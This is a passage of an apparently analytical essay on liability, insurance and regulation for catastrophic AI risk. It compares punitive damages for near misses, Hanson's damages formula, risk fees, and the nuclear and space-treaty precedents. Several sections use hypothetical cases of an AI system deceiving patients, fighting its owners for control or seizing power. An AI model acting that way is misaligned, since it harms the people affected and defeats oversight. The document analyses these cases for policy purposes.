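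| Chance of killing everyone | Award if a payable accident was certain | Award if it was 10% likely | Award if it was 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $80 million | $800 million | $8 billion |
| One in 100 million | $800 million | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| One in a million | $80 billion | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| One in a thousand | $80 trillion | $800 trillion | $8,000 trillion |

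In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that current insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, though he assumes a limit of $1 trillion in his paper. With a $10 billion limit, the scheme would handle the one-in-a-billion risk, and the one-in-100-million risk if payable accidents were fairly likely. With a $1 trillion limit, it would handle a one-in-a-million risk if the chance of a payable accident was at least 8%. It could not handle a one-in-a-thousand risk. The scheme therefore suits limited catastrophes, or very small risks of extinction, when smaller accidents are likely to come first.

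### Objections to the scheme

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few people hurt by an AI system could prove. The US Supreme Court also limits the size of these awards under the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage.

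Weil replies that punitive damages are mainly meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little, and that this purpose doesn't depend on malice. He doesn't expect courts to agree, since they did not adopt a similar argument by Shavell and fellow economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. He has more hope for a statute, which would also give developers the advance notice that due process requires. The statute should also change how courts value death. The law in almost every state ignores what a life was worth to the person who lost it, so the damages for a quick and painless extinction would, strictly speaking, be zero.

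N is also hard to estimate. Weil suggests that testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If the first is 10% and the second is one in 10,000, the combined chance is one in 100,000, and a $1 trillion catastrophe adds $10 million to N. The total is a minimum because the testers will miss some possibilities.

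Juries would choose between rival experts' estimates. Weil thinks this is good enough as long as juries are not biased in one direction, and points out that regulators must estimate the same risks. But even then, the average award can be far too high. If juries are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten, the awards before any scaling will be $800 billion or $8 billion. They average $404 billion, about five times the correct figure of $80 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that with verdicts this erratic, developers may find it safer to invest in strong legal teams than in preventing harm.

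A more serious problem is that a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it could train its model never to deceive patients while leaving in place whatever might lead the model to seize power. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few payable accidents. The second reading of CT gives some protection, because halving the chance of a small accident doubles the award, so the developer saves nothing on punitive damages. But this works only while the developer can pay, so the scheme gives the worst incentives where the risk is greatest. If a developer faces an award of $8 trillion, halving the risk of extinction would reduce the award to $4 trillion and still leave it bankrupt, whereas halving the chance of the small accident would halve its chance of bankruptcy.

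It may also seem unfair to charge a developer for harm that did not happen. The developer did not cause the catastrophe, so causing harm can't justify the charge. Weil compares the law of attempted murder, which punishes an attacker more severely for trying to kill, but the developer, unlike the attacker, did not mean to kill. One-sided risk is a better reason, because the developer did make everyone less secure. But then every developer that ran the risk should pay, not just the one that happened to have an accident, and the injured participants have no better claim to the $2 billion than anyone else who was in danger. The award is therefore easier to defend as a price for taking the risk than as a debt to the people who sue, and Weil has suggested that some of the money might go elsewhere.

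### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed punitive damages for near misses in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson reasons that such a disaster requires so many particular steps that near misses should be much more common than the disaster itself. He would make developers strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

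D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims, and the legislature would choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. The exponent n is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven of these are that the AI was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceiving people, greatly changing its values, fighting its owners for control, and stealing property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

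Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. The clinical trial did $10 million of harm, and three conditions arguably contributed: the system acted as an agent, it deceived people, and its owners monitored it badly. The damages would be ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³, or $540 million. If the system had also fought its owners for control, they would be $1.62 billion, and if all eight conditions had contributed, about $131 billion. Because of M, a failed attempt to seize control would be expensive for the developer even if it did almost no damage.

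A jury can count conditions without estimating the probability of extinction, so people who disagree about that probability could accept the formula. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and several of them are matters of degree. It may also be outdated, since frontier models now commonly act as agents and handle a wide range of tasks, and those two conditions alone would multiply the damages by nine. But under this formula, unlike Weil's, developers would know in advance that deception triples what they owe.

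### Charging for the risk in advance

If the award is a price for taking a risk, a government could collect it before anything goes wrong. Trout proposes that developers pay the state a fee for each large training run, based on estimates of the risk. A developer would pay $80 billion for a run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, whether or not a smaller accident ever happened. There would be no need to scale the sum up to $8 trillion, and a developer could not avoid the fee by suppressing small accidents. Few developers could afford even $80 billion, but stopping runs with so large an expected loss is part of the fee's purpose.

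A government agency would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

Weil prefers a remedy that applies only after an accident. He argues that two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and that nobody can yet measure the difference beforehand, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. This objection applies to Trout's fee to the extent that the fee depends on the amount of computation, as Trout recommends. It would have less force if the experts also judged each developer's precautions.

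### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance would address a related weakness of liability, which is that a judgment-proof developer can lose no more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion stopped at the basic safety regime although its model might do $200 billion of damage. If the law required it to insure against the full $200 billion, and an insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one. The developer would then spend another $190 million on the comprehensive regime to save $1.8 billion in premiums.

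Insurers would also judge the risk more cautiously than developers. Trout makes this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), noting that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous models and bar deployment by any developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to self-insure. A reply to Hanson, *foom liability*, argues that requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage would be better than pausing research.

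Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI-related damage. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. If the law requires cover that insurers won't sell, the requirement effectively bans the activity.

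Insurers may also fail to reduce the risks they do cover. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw this lesson from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Companies had kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. They judged customers' security by questionnaire and set prices mostly by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might save nothing. Lawyers sometimes kept the causes of an attack out of the records for fear of lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability in similar ways without making AI systems much safer.

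Trout replies that insurers of rare disasters would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not lose customers to less demanding rivals and would share the benefit of safety research. American nuclear insurers do send engineers to inspect plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly favours a dedicated insurer for catastrophic AI risks, perhaps one that the developers own together and lend engineers to. These are good answers to the problem of competition, but nobody can yet reliably calculate how a frontier model might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor.

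### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear plants while an accident could bankrupt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover. Ordinary insurers provide the first, about $500 million. Nuclear operators provide the second, about $13 billion, to which they all contribute after a serious accident at any plant. The government provides the third. The Act caps the industry's liability at the top of the second layer, and Congress has promised only to consider what compensation to provide for losses above that cap.

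The Act also directs claims to a single source of money. Victims may sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the plant operator's insurance covers whoever turns out to be liable. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator. Tran reports that in Europe the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the state where the plant stands and €300 million from the member states together.

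The shared second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout describes how, when one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. An AI industry with a handful of leading developers could create a similar institute, though the developers would be inspecting their closest competitors.

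Trout proposes that AI developers should have strict, limited and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability should be strict because developers are best placed to prevent these events and impose far more risk on others than others impose on them. It should be exclusive so that insurers need to cover only one company for each accident and can offer that company more coverage. But a customer that deployed a model recklessly might then pay nothing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, leaves existing claims in place.

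The cap is the most controversial part. Trout argues that a developer's assets limit its liability anyway, so victims would get more under a cap well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, than under unlimited liability against a bankrupt company. Without a cap, the premiums would be prohibitive. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only reduce their activity. But strict liability is meant partly to reduce activity that does more harm than good.

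Weil rejects a nuclear-style cap on liability for AI. Engineers know how to run reactors safely, he argues, so regulation can control the risk that the cap leaves with the public. But he says nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so developers or their insurers should bear the risk of the worst accidents. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people rather than to prevent catastrophes.

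### Does a cap move the loss to the public?

Suppose a model causes $1 trillion of damage, the developer's liability is capped at $200 billion, and taxpayers provide the other $800 billion. The victims receive full compensation, so the cap is consistent with their claim to equal security. But the taxpayers did not build the model, and the developer kept the profits from it. This arrangement seems to violate Keating's principle that those who profit from an activity should share its losses.

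A government can remove much of the unfairness by charging for its promise. If the chance of this disaster is 0.1% a year, the promise is worth $800 million a year. A developer that pays that sum is buying insurance from the public rather than receiving a subsidy. The nuclear scheme has brought the American government a modest net revenue, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But the scheme calculated its fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, as Trout points out, so operators could not lower their fees by being more careful.

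Without a cap, the public might end up paying anyway, because a bankrupt developer could not cover the $800 billion and a government would find it hard to leave the victims with nothing. Unlimited liability can also encourage recklessness after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit and, with little left to lose, gambles on quickly building a more powerful model. An insured developer with capped liability would have less reason to do this.

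Fairness therefore permits a cap on developers' liability if they pay the full price of the public's promise to cover losses above it and victims can rely on receiving the money. The Price-Anderson Act fails the second condition because compensation above the cap depends on a later decision by Congress. State backing helps much less with irreplaceable losses, and Trout accepts that human extinction would leave governments as judgment-proof as companies.

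### Strict liability between states

An American scheme might also not compensate people harmed abroad, such as a farmer in Kenya. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 offers a model for harm that crosses borders. Under it, a state that launches an object into space must pay for the damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, however careful the state was. If two satellites collide in orbit, a state pays only if it was at fault. Fletcher made the same distinction between an aircraft that falls on a house and two aircraft that collide. The treaty sets no cap on liability, and a state is liable even if a private company built and launched the satellite. This liability gives states a reason to license launches and require insurance, as the United States does.

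In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada searched for the pieces and claimed just over 6 million Canadian dollars. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability.

A similar treaty for AI could let Kenya claim from the United States for harm by an American model, without proving that anyone was careless. But the harm could be harder to trace to a country than harm from a fallen satellite, which investigators can usually identify. An attacker can hide which model he used, and a published model may have passed through many countries. The Soviet Union also paid only half of a small claim, which suggests that a country might not pay a very large one in full. Weil suggests a different treaty, under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each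 other's court judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible.

### Liability or rules in advance

All these schemes put a price on risk. A government can also forbid developers to take the risk until they have met certain conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they would use tort law to fill the gaps in regulation. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they point out that lawsuits are slow and that victims may not know AI was involved. On the other hand, tort law adapts to new facts case by case, and companies may find many courts harder to influence than one agency.

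Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors, wrote in September 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and that regulation in advance was urgently needed. He also suggests making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators. Directors could then be made to pay even if the company went bankrupt, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

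Weil would put liability ahead of safety rules. To write such rules, a regulator has to know how large the risk is and what to do about it, and developers know more about both. Rules, like negligence law, also give developers little reason to discover new precautions. Weil still supports rules where liability has gaps, as it does for some risks from open-weight release.

Weil's argument is persuasive against a detailed rulebook, but less so against licensing. A regulator can refuse a license to a developer that can't show its model is safe, even if the regulator doesn't know how to make it safe. Weil distrusts this kind of yes-or-no decision and would rather have the regulator set the amount of insurance and let insurers decide whether the model is safe enough to cover. That works for damage to power stations, but no insurer would ever have to pay a claim for extinction, so insurers would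 have no financial reason to price that risk properly.

California's current law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but it does not require them to get a license. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it limits the penalty to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They still welcome the law because the reports would provide data that insurers and regulators lack. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Victims of that misuse would lose the right to sue the developer in exchange for safety standards they had no part in negotiating.

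A government could instead impose much stronger rules that require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It could also give itself the power to block training runs that look too dangerous.

Such rules might protect established companies from competition, since large developers can afford evaluators more easily than new ones. But they address the problems that liability handles worst. Evaluators inside a company can examine a model before anyone has been hurt, even if the company uses it only internally. A power to block training works even if the developer is bankrupt or money cannot compensate for the harm.

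The government may still allow a training run that it should have blocked, and people hurt by the resulting model would then need a claim against the developer. Both sides of the debate recognise this. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be cautious about letting a developer escape liability because it followed the regulations, and Weil wants any new statute to say expressly that it preserves the right to sue.
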